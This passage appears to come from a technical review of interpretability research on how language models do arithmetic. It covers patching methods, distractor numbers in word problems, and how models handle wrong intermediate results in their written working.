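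But replacing an operand can reveal only the components that handle what differs between the two numbers. For example, 17 and 27 have the same last digit, so a component that handles only the last digit would have almost the same activation in both runs. Patching it would give a ρ near 0 even if the model couldn't subtract without it. If 17 were replaced with 18 instead, the same component would seem important, while one that handles the tens would seem unimportant. Adding noise avoids this problem because it disturbs everything about the operand at once.

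### Which digit to change

A remedy is to use several replacements that each change one thing. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside language models, provides seven kinds of replacement for arithmetic and illustrates them on "The sum of 27 and 64 is". The last column of the table applies the same changes to 52 − 17 = 35.

| What changes | Their example (27 + 64 = 91) | Applied to 52 − 17 = 35 |
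|---|---|---|
| Both operands, at random | 42 + 29 = 71 | 84 − 31 = 53 |
| Ones digit of the first operand | 24 + 64 = 88 | 53 − 17 = 36 |
| Ones digit of the second operand | 27 + 61 = 88 | 52 − 19 = 33 |
| Tens digit of the first operand | 47 + 64 = 111 | 72 − 17 = 55 |
| Tens digit of the second operand | 27 + 44 = 71 | 52 − 27 = 25 |
| Carry from the ones | 21 + 60 = 81 | 57 − 12 = 45 |
| Carry from the tens | 77 + 64 = 141 | 12 − 17 = −5 |

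The sixth row is the most precise test. In both 52 − 17 and 57 − 12, the operands have tens digits 5 and 1, and the answer ends in 5. Only the first problem needs a borrow, which lowers the answer from 45 to 35, so patching between the two problems tests for the borrow. The benchmark has no subtraction like the one in the last row because it excludes negative answers.

Most of the benchmark's own comparisons use the first row to test methods for finding a circuit, a small set of connections that accounts for most of the model's behavior on a task. To score a circuit, Mueller and colleagues keep its connections and replace everything outside it with activations from the changed problem. They then measure the distance between the circuit and the complete model in how strongly each favors the right answer, over circuits of many sizes. A distance of 0 would be a perfect match.

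For subtraction in Llama-3.1 8B, randomly chosen connections gave a distance of 0.75. Ranking connections by the estimated effect of replacing them with an average gave 0.07, and the same method with random replacement operands gave 0.01. Mueller and colleagues point out that this comparison favours replacement operands, because they scored all the circuits with replacement operands too. The difference between 0.07 and 0.01 is also small compared with the gap between either result and random connections.

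Mueller and colleagues also tested whether part of a model's activations holds the carry in two-digit addition. For example, 17 + 25 = 42 has a carry from the ones, but 30 + 47 does not. Copying only the carry value from the second problem into the first should change the answer to 32. The best method produced the expected answers in 65% of cases in the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, compared with 45% for replacing the whole vector. The researchers see only faint signs of success in Llama and results no better than chance in Gemma-2 2B. Much like Dalton, they suggest that the models may have no separate carry variable or may store it in a form that these methods can't isolate. They did not run the equivalent test for borrowing.

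### When the operation changes too

The choice of replacement also affects comparisons between tasks. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) looked for circuits in five open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Their calculation task had three terms, and each replacement changed the whole expression, for example from 2 × 12 + 3 to 13 − 4 + 9. The resulting circuit reflects every difference between the expressions, including the operators, so it can't show by itself how the model moves operands. Stolfo and colleagues had changed operands and operators in separate experiments to keep their effects apart.

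Kisako and colleagues then used the circuit from one task to solve another. The table shows part of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, with circuits containing the top 2.5% of connections. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the model does on the replaced input, and 1 means it matches the complete model.

| Circuit found on | Calculating (digits) | Calculating (number words) | Spelling out the expression | Subject–verb agreement |
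|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating (digits) | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Calculating (number words) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Spelling out the expression | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1.60 |

The calculation circuit found with digits ("2", "12") and the one found with number words ("two", "twelve") are nearly interchangeable. The language circuit does much worse on calculations, and the researchers conclude that arithmetic and language use largely separate circuits. But the language circuit still scores 0.23 on calculations, compared with 0.58 for the calculation circuit. Testing random circuits of the same size would show whether a random 2.5% of the connections can do as well.

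Changing numbers in one task and words in the other doesn't fully explain why the circuits differ. The spelling task used the same pairs of expressions as the calculation task but asked the model to write them out in words, and the circuits from these two tasks still overlapped little.

The spelling circuit nevertheless scored 0.41 on calculations, about 70% of the calculation circuit's score. Both tasks require the model to bring numbers from the expression to the answer position, which may partly explain why the spelling circuit transferred. Kisako and colleagues offer another explanation, that the spelling circuits contained more connections than they needed. When they made each circuit in Qwen3-8B only as large as its task required, the spelling circuits transferred less well.

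### Replacements that keep the length

All the replacements so far keep the number of tokens the same. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from damaged inputs, uses patching only for replaced and misspelled words, because after a deletion or an added distractor the tokens in the original and damaged inputs no longer line up.

Two of the four corruptions of 52 − 17, the missing operand and the distractor, therefore need a different design. For a distractor, the experimenter can include an extra number in both prompts and change only its value. For a missing operand, the experimenter can instead keep the 17 in the prompt and block attention to it. If the answer position can't attend to the 17 in any layer and gets no information about it through other tokens, the operand is missing from the calculation even though the text is complete.

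Mamidanna and colleagues came close to this when they stopped the last token from attending to the others in layer 15. They report how much accuracy fell, but not what Llama output instead. If it answered 52 − 17 with 52, it would have treated 17 as zero. Varied but plausible answers would suggest that it had substituted a typical number, much as models do when someone deletes an operand from a word problem.

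## Where in the computation does a distractor number do its damage?

A model that answers 26 to the problem with 9 small apples has planned an extra subtraction, while one that answers 43 has used the 9 in place of the 17. Qu and Gomes, in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (September 2026), traced such failures inside Llama-3.3-70B and concluded that distractors corrupt the plan. Their evidence is fairly good on when the damage happens but weaker on which attention heads are responsible, and only part of the evidence about heads holds up in two smaller models.

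### Operations first, then numbers

Planning and binding can fail separately only if the model does them at least partly separately. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in the 32-layer Llama-3 8B on short word problems under direct prompting. The operation reached the last token around layers 13 and 14, the operands followed in layers 15 and 16, and MLP blocks began computing the answer at layer 18. Mamidanna and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B also transfers the operands of a bare equation in layers 15 and 16.

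To check the order, Cheng and colleagues copied the last token's vector from a story that needs 5 + 3 into one that needs 11 − 7. Copying at layer 14 made the model more likely to answer 18, which is 11 + 7, so the vector had carried over the addition but not the numbers. From layer 15 on, it also carried over the 5 and the 3, and the answer moved to 8. The operation transferred even from a story without numbers. Copying from a problem with the answer *x* − *y* into one that needs 5 + 3 pushed the model towards 2, which is 5 − 3.

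Qu and Gomes extended this account to longer problems, chain of thought and distractors. They divide the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B into four stages:

| Stage | Ends at layer | What changes at the last token before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | 22 | probes can no longer read names and objects from the story, but can read the operations |
| Operation planning | 36 | vectors for differently structured problems move further apart |
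| Operand binding | 40 | probes can read the operands |
| Computation | 80 | probes can read the answer |

The boundaries come from 1,200 problems that the model solved under direct prompting. At each layer, the researchers measured how similar the vectors were between problems from the same template and between problems from different templates. At layers 22 and 36, only vectors from different templates became less similar, which suggests that the model had added information about the problem's structure. At layer 40, vectors from the same template also became less similar, as expected when the model adds information about the particular numbers.

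Linear probes support most of this. At layer 22, their accuracy on story words fell from 78% to 53%, which is about chance. Accuracy on operands jumped from chance to 77% at layer 40, and accuracy on the answer reached 93% by the last layer. The boundary at layer 80 is not much of a finding, since that is the last layer and the model has to finish by then.

The probes found nothing new at layer 36. Training a probe requires a correct label, and a plan has no single correct label because the same calculation can be planned in several equivalent ways. The evidence that planning ends at layer 36 therefore comes from patching.

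The stages come in the same order and at similar relative depths in the 70-billion-parameter model and the smaller Llama-3 8B. In the larger model, planning ends 45% of the way through and binding ends 50% of the way through. In the smaller one, the operation is in place after about 44% of the layers and the operands after 47% to 50%.

### What patching shows about layers 36 and 40

To find where in the model planning happens, Qu and Gomes paired each problem with a version that needs one more operation. For example, a shop might sell 17 of its 52 apples (answer 35), and in the longer version it might then receive 20 more (answer 55). They padded the shorter problem to the same length and used only the 3,763 pairs in which the model solved both problems. One layer at a time, they replaced all the longer question's vectors with those of the shorter question, then let the model write its working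 and answer.

Here ρ is calculated from the log-probability of the target's correct answer, 55, instead of the source's. A ρ of 1 means that 55 has become as unlikely as it is when the model reads the shorter problem, but it doesn't show that the model now answers 35. ρ was 1.00 before layer 22 and fell to 0.21 by layer 36. By then, most of the necessary information about the operations had evidently reached the later tokens, so changing the question no longer made much difference.

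A second experiment gave both problems the same written working, which in the apple example would be "52 − 17 = 35". This completes the shorter problem but leaves the longer one a step short. The researchers copied only the vector at the last token of the working and measured the log-probability of the marker that the model writes before its final answer. The effect rose from 0.08 at layer 30 to 0.88 at layer 36, so by that layer the vector carries information about whether the working is finished. This information could come from a stored plan or from a simpler signal that no steps remain.

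For operand binding, the two problems came from the same template and differed only in their values, like 52 − 17 and 80 − 31. Overwriting the question had an effect of 0.62 at layer 39 but only 0.26 at layer 40, again measured on the target's correct answer. The model can therefore still pick up the new values from the question until layer 40. More than a third of the effect had already disappeared by layer 39, so some information about the values must move earlier.

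Direct prompting gave similar results. When Qu and Gomes copied only the vector just before the answer, the effect rose from 0.12 at layer 39 to 0.48 at layer 40. The attention output alone had an effect of 0.32 at layer 40 and none immediately afterwards, while the MLP blocks mattered only later. Attention therefore seems to move the operands to the answer position, as it does for bare equations.

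### A neutral clause with the same digits

A distractor adds words and digits to a problem, and it may also lead the model to calculate with an irrelevant number. To isolate this last effect, the researchers compared each distractor with a neutral clause containing the same digits and padded the texts to equal length. For "9 of the remaining apples are small", a neutral counterpart could be "the shop is at 9 Mill Street". Another version replaced the digits with words such as "some". Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three distractors for each template, the researchers chose one by hand, and a program filled in matching names and numbers.

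These are Llama-3.3-70B's scores, in per cent:

| Added clause | Chain of thought | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 24.1 |
| Neutral, without digits | 94.1 | 23.7 |
| Neutral, with the distractor's digits | 89.8 | 17.4 |
| Distractor | 78.0 | 14.0 |

With a chain of thought, adding digits to an otherwise neutral clause lowers accuracy by about four points, and a clause that invites a calculation lowers it by another twelve. Under direct prompting, the neutral clause with digits causes two thirds of the loss. Comparing these clauses separates the effect of a number from the effect of an extra sentence more cleanly than inserting general facts or sentences from other problems does.

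The main test used 346 pairs in which the model solved the problem with the neutral clause but failed with the distractor. Qu and Gomes copied the question's vectors from the neutral version into the failing one. The effect, ρ, was complete through layer 22 but had fallen to 0.10 by layer 36. They describe the measure only as the log-probability of the "final answer", which could mean the correct answer or the wrong one. In either case, a ρ of 1 means that this answer became as likely as it is with the neutral clause, but only a rise in the correct answer's probability would count as a rescue.

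The comparison with the binding experiment is the strongest argument for a faulty plan. In that experiment, changing the values in the question at layer 39 still had more than half its full effect. If the distractor did its damage when the model fetches the numbers at layer 40, replacing the question's vectors a few layers earlier should have repaired much of it. But by layer 36, replacing them repaired almost nothing. The neutral clause without digits gave the same pattern.

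However, this timing doesn't fully distinguish an extra step from a misplaced number. A model could, before layer 36, identify the 9 as the number of apples sold, then fetch the 9 at layer 40. Its answer would be 43, a binding error by the definition used so far, but the patching experiment would attribute it to the planning stage. Sorting the wrong answers by the calculation that produces them (one gives 26, the other 43) would help to distinguish the two errors without access to the model's internals.

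The result may also depend on the newly written distractors. Remarks about small apples can prompt an extra subtraction, whereas "the bakery next door sold 9 apples" adds a number that the model could use in place of the 17, which might cause more binding errors. The 346 pairs come from only 25 templates, so a few distractors could strongly affect the result.

Yang and colleagues, whose GSM-DC tests included Llama-3.3-70B, concluded that irrelevant context affects both the choice of steps and the accuracy of the arithmetic.

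### Removing and doubling the planning heads

To find the attention heads involved, Qu and Gomes looked for the point where the model's own working first goes wrong. They took the first sentence that uses a number found only in the distractor, such as "Then 9 are small, so 35 − 9 = 26", and called its opening token *t*\*. For each head *h*, they calculated how much its attention to the distractor clause *C* raises or lowers the score of that token:

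$$\mathrm{DLA}_h = \sum_{p \in C} \alpha_h[r,p]\; w_{t^*}^{\top} W_O^h V_p^h.$$

Here *r* is the position just before *t*\*, and α is the head's attention from *r* to token *p* of the distractor. The other factor measures how strongly the information copied from *p* favours *t*\*, and can be negative. In layers 23 to 36, the outputs of 134 heads counted against the distracted sentence and those of 163 counted for it.

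The researchers then removed the output of these heads (multiplying it by 0) or doubled it (multiplying it by 2) throughout the prompt and the working. They repeated this in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B, choosing the heads separately for each model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. They selected the problems so that accuracy before the change was 100% in the upper three rows and 0% in the lower three.

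| Intervention | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved problems, heads "against" removed | 47 | 27 | 0 |
| Solved problems, heads "for" removed | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| Solved problems, random heads removed | 98 | 82 | 91 |
| Distractor failures, heads "against" doubled | 51 | 31 | 26 |
| Distractor failures, heads "for" doubled | 33 | 37 | 24 |
| Distractor failures, random heads doubled | 19 | 22 | 21 |

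After both groups of heads were removed, Llama correctly answered only 2% of the problems it had solved before. These problems contained no distractor, so the model needs the heads for ordinary word problems too.

The random heads make a poor comparison because they all came from outside the planning layers, 23 to 36. Removing 297 heads from the planning layers takes out about 21 per layer, while removing the same number from the other 66 layers takes out fewer than five per layer. More than a quarter of all heads in the planning layers passed the selection threshold, and removing that many others from the same layers might also cripple the model, whatever those heads do. Removing a random sample of heads from the planning layers would show whether the selected heads matter more than the others there.

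The mistakes are more informative. Two annotators classified 60 failures from the model without its planning heads and 60 from the model without random heads, not knowing which heads were missing. They agreed that 91% of the failures without the planning heads involved wrong or missing operations, compared with 10% of those without random heads. In one problem, fog takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a city 42 miles wide, so covering the city takes 398 / 3 × 42 = 5,572 minutes. Without the random heads, Llama set up the calculation correctly but answered 5,570. Without the planning heads, it worked out the time per mile, then left out the multiplication and answered 398. This supports the planning account but doesn't prove it, because a badly damaged model might drop steps for other reasons.

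Doubling the heads "against" the distractor corrected 51% of the failures in Llama, but doubling random heads also corrected 19%. The model had failed every one of these problems, so any disturbance could only leave the score at zero or raise it. The gain specific to the selected heads is therefore closer to 32 percentage points.

It is harder to explain why doubling the heads "for" the distractor also helped. Qu and Gomes point out that their score measures only a head's direct contribution to one token, whereas doubling a head changes everything it does while the model writes. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that "for" and "against" don't describe the heads' overall roles.

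The published recovery rates also leave out any problems that the model solved despite the distractor but gets wrong after the heads are doubled. Llama fails 22% of the distractor problems, so correcting 51% of those would raise accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Overall accuracy would still fall if doubling the heads made Llama fail more than one in seven of the problems it had solved.

### What replicates in Gemma and Qwen?

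The order of the stages replicates in Gemma and Qwen. Planning ends about 65% of the way through each model, at layer 27 of 42 in Gemma and layer 31 of 48 in Qwen, and operand binding ends five or six layers later. In both models, copying the question from the neutral version stops working within the planning layers. Distractors also cause similar or larger losses with a chain of thought, 30.3 points in Gemma and 15.6 in Qwen.

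The damage from removing heads also replicates, with the same weakness in the comparison. In Qwen, doubling the selected heads corrected 26% or 24% of the failures, compared with 21% for random heads, with margins of error of eight or nine points in either direction. Qu and Gomes count this as a replication of the rescue, but the difference is too small to support that. The gain in Gemma is larger, but it comes mainly from the heads labelled "for" the distractor, the reverse of the pattern in Llama.

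*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) also suggests that failures are easier to locate in Llama than in Qwen. The researchers changed names or number formats in problems, such as "$5" to "5 dollars", then patched vectors from the original problem into the changed one. This corrected 43 of 60 failures in Llama-3-8B, but only 3 of 60 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that the failures in Mistral and Qwen are spread across the network.

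That conclusion needs caution, because copying the original vectors into the earliest layers should nearly restore the original text and so correct most failures in any model. A complete lack of success may be partly due to the method, for example if "5 dollars" shifts the tokens so that the two problems no longer line up. The study also didn't test distractors, so it can't show where an irrelevant number does its damage.

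### Does attention to the distractor cause the error?

If attention heads that attend to the distractor cause errors, the model might attend to it more when it answers wrongly. Lee, Jo and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3-4B-Thinking (*Lost in the Noise*, January 2026). They added misleading text to simple arithmetic questions. In a question about a cat and a dog, for example, the added sentence gives a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams and the dog 148 grams. The model gave the added text far more attention while generating wrong answers than while generating correct ones.

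The finding is correlational because Lee and colleagues measured attention but did not change it. The extra attention could be a result of the error, since a model that is already going to use the 325 has to attend to it while writing the calculation. Some distractor sentences could also attract more attention and cause more errors, even if the attention itself made no difference.

Attention alone also doesn't show what a head does with the information. In Qu and Gomes's formula, attention is one of two factors, and the other can be positive or negative. The 134 heads "against" the distractor attend to it but make the distracted sentence less likely. Lee and colleagues likewise accept that a model may attend to a distractor in order to filter it out.

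Establishing a cause requires changing the attention and observing the answer. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, did this in Llama-3.2-3B, with questions whose answer was in one of 20 documents. If a head gave the relevant document a share π of its attention, they changed the share to

$$\pi' = \pi^{\tau},$$

and rescaled the rest so that the total stayed at 1. With τ = 0.1, a share of 20% becomes about 85%. Applying this to the 20 heads that normally attended most to the relevant document raised accuracy from 59% to 91.6%. Reducing their attention to that document instead lowered accuracy to 32%. Increasing it in a similar number of random heads made almost no difference. Attention to the right text clearly affects the answer in this task, but finding a fact in a document is not arithmetic.

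A distractor may also reach the answer indirectly. *Back to the Question* (2026) tested this in models that read images and text, by adding irrelevant images and blocking attention to them. Blocking the direct route from the images to the answer position had a recovery rate of only 3%, whereas stopping the text tokens from attending to the images was effective. If word problems work similarly, later words in the question could pick up the distractor's influence and pass it on, and a measurement at the answer position would miss it.

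The same kind of blocking could show whether the error in the apple problem comes from a faulty plan or faulty binding. If the remark about small apples corrupts the plan, then stopping all later tokens from attending to it in layers 23 to 36 should restore the answer 35. With attention to the remark blocked only around layer 40, the model should still do the unnecessary subtraction, but with a number other than 9.

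## What happens when an intermediate result is replaced with a wrong number?

When a model writes out its working, each intermediate result is used in a later step. If an experimenter changes one of these numbers, models with 3 or 4 billion parameters usually carry the error through to the answer, while most large models from 2025 recover the right value. The outcome also depends on the task and on where the wrong number is. Models with 1 or 2 billion parameters hardly ever give the right answer if the last number in the working is wrong, even when every earlier step is correct.

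### Propagate, correct or bypass

In the problem where the shop sells 17 of its 52 apples and then receives 20 more, the experimenter changes the written 35 to 38 and lets the model continue. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, distinguish three responses:

| Response | What the model might write next | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | 38 + 20 = 58 | 58 |
| Correction | Wait, 52 − 17 is 35, not 38. 35 + 20 = 55 | 55 |
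| Bypass | 35 + 20 = 55 | 55 |

Correction and bypass can be distinguished only by examining the continuation, and the boundary between them is unclear. Jia and Mu had a language model classify more than 15,000 continuations that had not propagated the error. The share it labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how its instructions defined the two responses. Two people who labelled a sample of 500 continuations agreed with each other almost every time, but they labelled as bypass many responses that the main version of the automatic judge had called corrections. Propagation rates don't depend on how correction and bypass are defined, so they are the safer measure.

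### A wrong result halfway through

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first few steps of a correct solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. They then changed the result of one equation in those steps and asked again. Each model completed both versions of 100 problems, with these percentages correct:

| Model | Correct steps | One wrong result | Change (points) |
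|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 | −58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 | −56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 | −35 |
| Ministral 8B | 98 | 69 | −29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 73 | −25 |
| Mistral Large | 97 | 89 | −8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 | −7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 98 | 92 | −6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99 | 94 | −5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99 | 95 | −4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99 | 96 | −3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 | +1 |
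| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 98 | +1 |

Each model answered both versions, which allows a rough check of whether the small drops are due to chance. GPT-5.2 failed only one problem when the steps were correct. With the wrong result, it must have either failed seven problems it had otherwise solved and still missed that one, or failed eight and solved that one. Either split would be unusual if the wrong result made no difference (p ≈ 0.02 or 0.04 in an exact McNemar test). Qwen3-235B's drop of three points could easily be chance. None of these models is newer than 2025, so the table doesn't show how the frontier models of late 2026 perform.

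Larger models generally kept more of their accuracy. The study's trend line relies on guessed sizes for the closed models, but the same pattern appears in the three Mistral models, whose sizes are known. The 3-billion-parameter model kept 28% of its accuracy, the 8-billion-parameter model kept 70%, and Mistral Large, with 675 billion parameters, kept 92%.

The published examples include all three responses. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons and receives 42 more, and the altered working gives 42 + 14 = 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27. In another, Carmen has $7 less than $40, and the altered working gives 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash recalculated 33 and pointed out the "typo". Mistral Large wrote that it would review the solution for mistakes, then gave 40 − 7 = 33 without mentioning the 89. The second error is much easier to spot because subtracting 7 can't make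 40 larger, so these examples don't allow a fair comparison of the three models.

In a related test, Aravindan and Kejriwal left the correct equation in place and added a sentence claiming that the problem's author believes a different result. This lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points on average, compared with 18 points when the wrong result replaced the correct one. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell by 7 points instead of 56. This suggests that even small models can usually pick the correct result when both are in the working, but often fail to recalculate one that has been replaced. The comparison is imperfect because some of the added claims were absurd, such as one that three quarters of 4,000 is −8,528.

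A wrong number can also cause an error without entering the calculation. In a problem about someone who does five more squats each day, the added claim was that 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B didn't use the 4, but it interpreted the problem as if the daily increase itself kept growing, and answered 60 instead of 45. If propagation is measured by counting wrong answers, this error would be included.

Even a correct result can mislead a model if its unit changes. Rewriting intermediate results in other units, such as 180 minutes as 10,800 seconds, lowered accuracy by 8.6 points on average and by 20 points for GPT-4o-mini. Part of this drop may be a scoring problem, since a question like "how long will it take?" doesn't specify a unit, and a correct answer in seconds could be marked wrong.

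### Does the error spread more on harder tasks?

Jia and Mu altered the models' own solutions to problems that the models had solved in at least three steps. They changed a number or an operator in one step, cut the solution off there and made the model continue. In a second version, they inserted a false statement in words, such as a confident assertion of a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Gemma-2-9B then ended with a wrong answer.

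| Change to the working | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| A number or an operator | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| A false statement | 6.5 | 18.6 |

Multistep arithmetic is a pure calculation task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Errors in numbers or operators spread about 16 times as often there as on GSM8K. With Llama-3.1-8B, they also spread more often on multistep arithmetic, about 78% of the time compared with 12% on GSM8K. Jia and Mu attribute this to how hard the problem is for the model. They suggest that the model can find the next result of an easy problem without the written one, but depends on what it has written when a problem is near the limit of its ability.

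They support this with a regression on 28,584 continuations, in which difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of change for 0.8%. But the regression measures difficulty by ranking the tasks, so any other difference between the tasks also counts as difficulty. Multistep arithmetic also makes up only about 5% of the data. Within it, altering a number or an operator caused 46 points more propagation than a false statement did, so both difficulty and the kind of change matter for arithmetic. Better evidence for the role of difficulty comes from 29 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, because the format and the kinds of false statement were the same in every subject. Propagation ranged from 7.5% in school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

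A model near the limit of its ability might also make an error after any disturbance to its working, even if it doesn't use the wrong number. Jia and Mu found that continuations that reused the inserted material gave wrong answers more often than those that bypassed it, so at least some of the errors come from carrying the wrong number forward. Making a harmless change at the same point, such as rewording a correct step, would show how many errors come from the disturbance alone.

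On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B reached a wrong answer in about 12% of Jia and Mu's continuations, but lost 35 points in Aravindan and Kejriwal's test. One likely reason for the difference is that Aravindan and Kejriwal always falsified the result of an equation, while an operator swap in Jia and Mu's test could turn "52 − 17 = 35" into "52 + 17 = 35", leaving the correct 35 for the next step. Jia and Mu's models also continued their own working on problems they had already solved, while Aravindan and Kejriwal's had to complete someone else's solution.

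The size of the error mattered little. Jia and Mu replaced a number *n* with *n* + 1, 2*n* or 2*n* + 3, which would turn 35 into 36, 70 or 73. Within each task, the propagation rate varied by no more than four points across these replacements. Gemma-2-9B evidently wasn't checking whether a number was plausible, since 73 apples left from a stock of 52 should be easier to reject than 36.

Replacing an early result leads to a wrong answer more often than replacing a late one. Across all tasks, 33.5% of replacements a quarter of the way through the working led to a wrong answer, compared with 22.5% of those three quarters of the way through. This is partly because an early result is more likely to be used in several later steps.

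Jia and Mu also tested a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained on a reasoning model's outputs. It propagated only 5.1% of the errors on GSM8K and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu suggest that its training taught it to check itself. But the altered steps came after the model's long initial reasoning, so if that reasoning stayed in the context, the model could instead have taken the correct result from there.

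Probes could predict from Gemma's activations whether it would propagate an error, with 86.2% accuracy. As with carries, controlling the behaviour was much harder. Pushing the activations along a single direction didn't change it, and the best combination of eight directions changed the response in 14 of the 57 cases where Gemma had propagated the error.

### A wrong number in the last place

In all these tests, the model still has calculations to write after the altered step. *The Readout Shortcut* tests what happens when the working is complete and the model only has to state the answer. It uses three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, and GSM8K problems that each model had solved on its own. The experimenter supplies the working as the start of the model's reply, followed by a marker that introduces the final answer.

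The table applies the study's conditions to the apple problem and shows the percentage of correct answers. The problem sets differ slightly between conditions.

| Working supplied | Apple problem | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 52 − 17 = 35, 35 + 20 = 55 | 100 | 99.6 | 60.4 |
| Wrong steps, right last number | 67 − 12 = 45, 45 + 26 = 55 | 100 | 99.1 | 58.0 |
| Everything wrong | 67 − 12 = 45, 45 + 26 = 71 | 7.9 | 11.7 | 3.7 |
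| Right steps, wrong last number | 52 − 17 = 35, 35 + 20 = 71 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Right steps, last number removed | 52 − 17 = 35 | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| The same, with a neutral closing sentence | 52 − 17 = 35. The answer is determined by the steps above. | 46.1 | 19.7 | 21.3 |
| No working | – | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Making every number before the last one wrong hardly affects the answer. When the last number is wrong, correct steps before it don't help, and Qwen gives that number as its answer in 92.4% of cases, Llama in 91.1% and Gemma in 57.4%. Gemma's scores are harder to interpret because it often failed to give the right answer even after correct working, apparently because of the format.

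Qwen's accuracy is 7.6% when the last number in the working is wrong, but 39.9% when that number is removed. Qwen could therefore have finished many of these calculations itself, but it didn't do so when there was a number to copy. It wasn't solving the problems from scratch, since it got only 10.6% right without any working. By the study's figures, about 87% of its correct answers with the last number removed needed just one more operation, like 35 + 20.

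The 39.9% probably understates what Qwen can do, because the shortened working still contains a number to copy, the 35, and Qwen must still answer immediately after the marker. In a separate test, the study took correct working and added a sentence that gave an earlier intermediate result as the answer, like "Therefore, the answer is 35". Qwen copied that number in 86% of cases, but Llama did so in only 25%. Llama mostly gave the correct answer, so it doesn't just copy whichever number comes last.

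### Copying a number or accepting a conclusion?

The study also added a sentence giving a wrong answer, such as "Therefore, the answer is 54", after the complete and correct working. Qwen and Llama gave that answer in about 95% of cases when it differed from the right one by one, and in 87% to 88% when it was a random number with the same number of digits.

The wording of the addition made a large difference, however. This table shows how often the models copied the wrong number, in per cent:

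| Added after correct working | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Therefore, the answer is 54. | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| But wait, actually it should be 54. | 77.0 | 84.6 |
| 54 | 44.8 | 26.0 |
| Note: 54 | 20.6 | 33.9 |

The models therefore mostly copy a number that the text presents as the answer, rather than just repeating the nearest number. *The Readout Shortcut* treats this as a shortcut that bypasses the reasoning, but it is also a sensible way to finish a solution. Someone who has done the calculation and written "the answer is 55" doesn't need to redo it before filling in the answer box. "But wait, actually it should be 54" reads like a correction, and a later correction normally takes precedence over the steps before it. The failure is that the models don't detect when the conclusion contradicts the steps.

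The position of the answer still matters. When the study moved the step containing the right answer to the front and shuffled the rest, Qwen solved 61.4% of the longer problems. It solved 68.5% with that step three quarters of the way through and 99.2% with it at the end.

On the 196 problems where Gemma responded properly to the unaltered working, it copied the added number in only 12% to 19% of cases. The figure was 57.4% in the earlier condition, where the wrong number had replaced the right answer, whereas here the right answer was still in the working. Gemma may be fairly good at choosing between two candidates and much worse at calculating an answer that isn't there.

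The two larger models in the study fit this reading. Qwen2.5-7B copied the added wrong number in 9.5% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 4.5% to 31.7%, depending on how that number was chosen. Yet when every number in the working was wrong, both models gave the right answer in no more than 1% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B also made more use of the steps than the smaller models did. Its accuracy fell by about 20 points when only the last number was right. Two models are too few to establish how the behaviour changes with size.

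Dalton found the same weakness in additions by Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. In ten additions that both an early version of the model and the finished model could solve without any working, the early version had written working that led to a wrong answer. Given this complete wrong working, the early version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the finished model seven times.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the copying depends heavily on a few attention heads. Removing the five heads that attended most to the answer in the working lowered accuracy from 99% to 79%, while removing five random heads had no effect. Of the 21 wrong answers, 14 were double or triple the right one, which suggests that the model was calculating instead of copying. In Qwen, the copying depends on more heads, and halving its accuracy required removing 17.

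These results concern how a model reads an answer from finished working. They don't show that the working was useless when the model wrote it, because the model still had to produce the last number. *The Readout Shortcut* also examined 500 solutions that the models wrote without interference. The final answer matched the last number in the working in 96% to 97% of all solutions and in 90% to 96% of those with wrong answers. The paper interprets this as a sign of the same copying. But a model that calculates its answer and makes a mistake in the last step would produce the same match, since it would repeat the wrong result as its answer.

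### Hiding a written step

An experimenter can also leave the text unchanged and stop the model from attending to part of it. A result hidden this way is like a missing operand, except that the model may be able to recover it from the surrounding steps. Dalton used this method to compare three training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. In the first stage the model imitates example answers, in the second it learns to prefer the better of two answers, and in the last it receives rewards for answers that a program can check.

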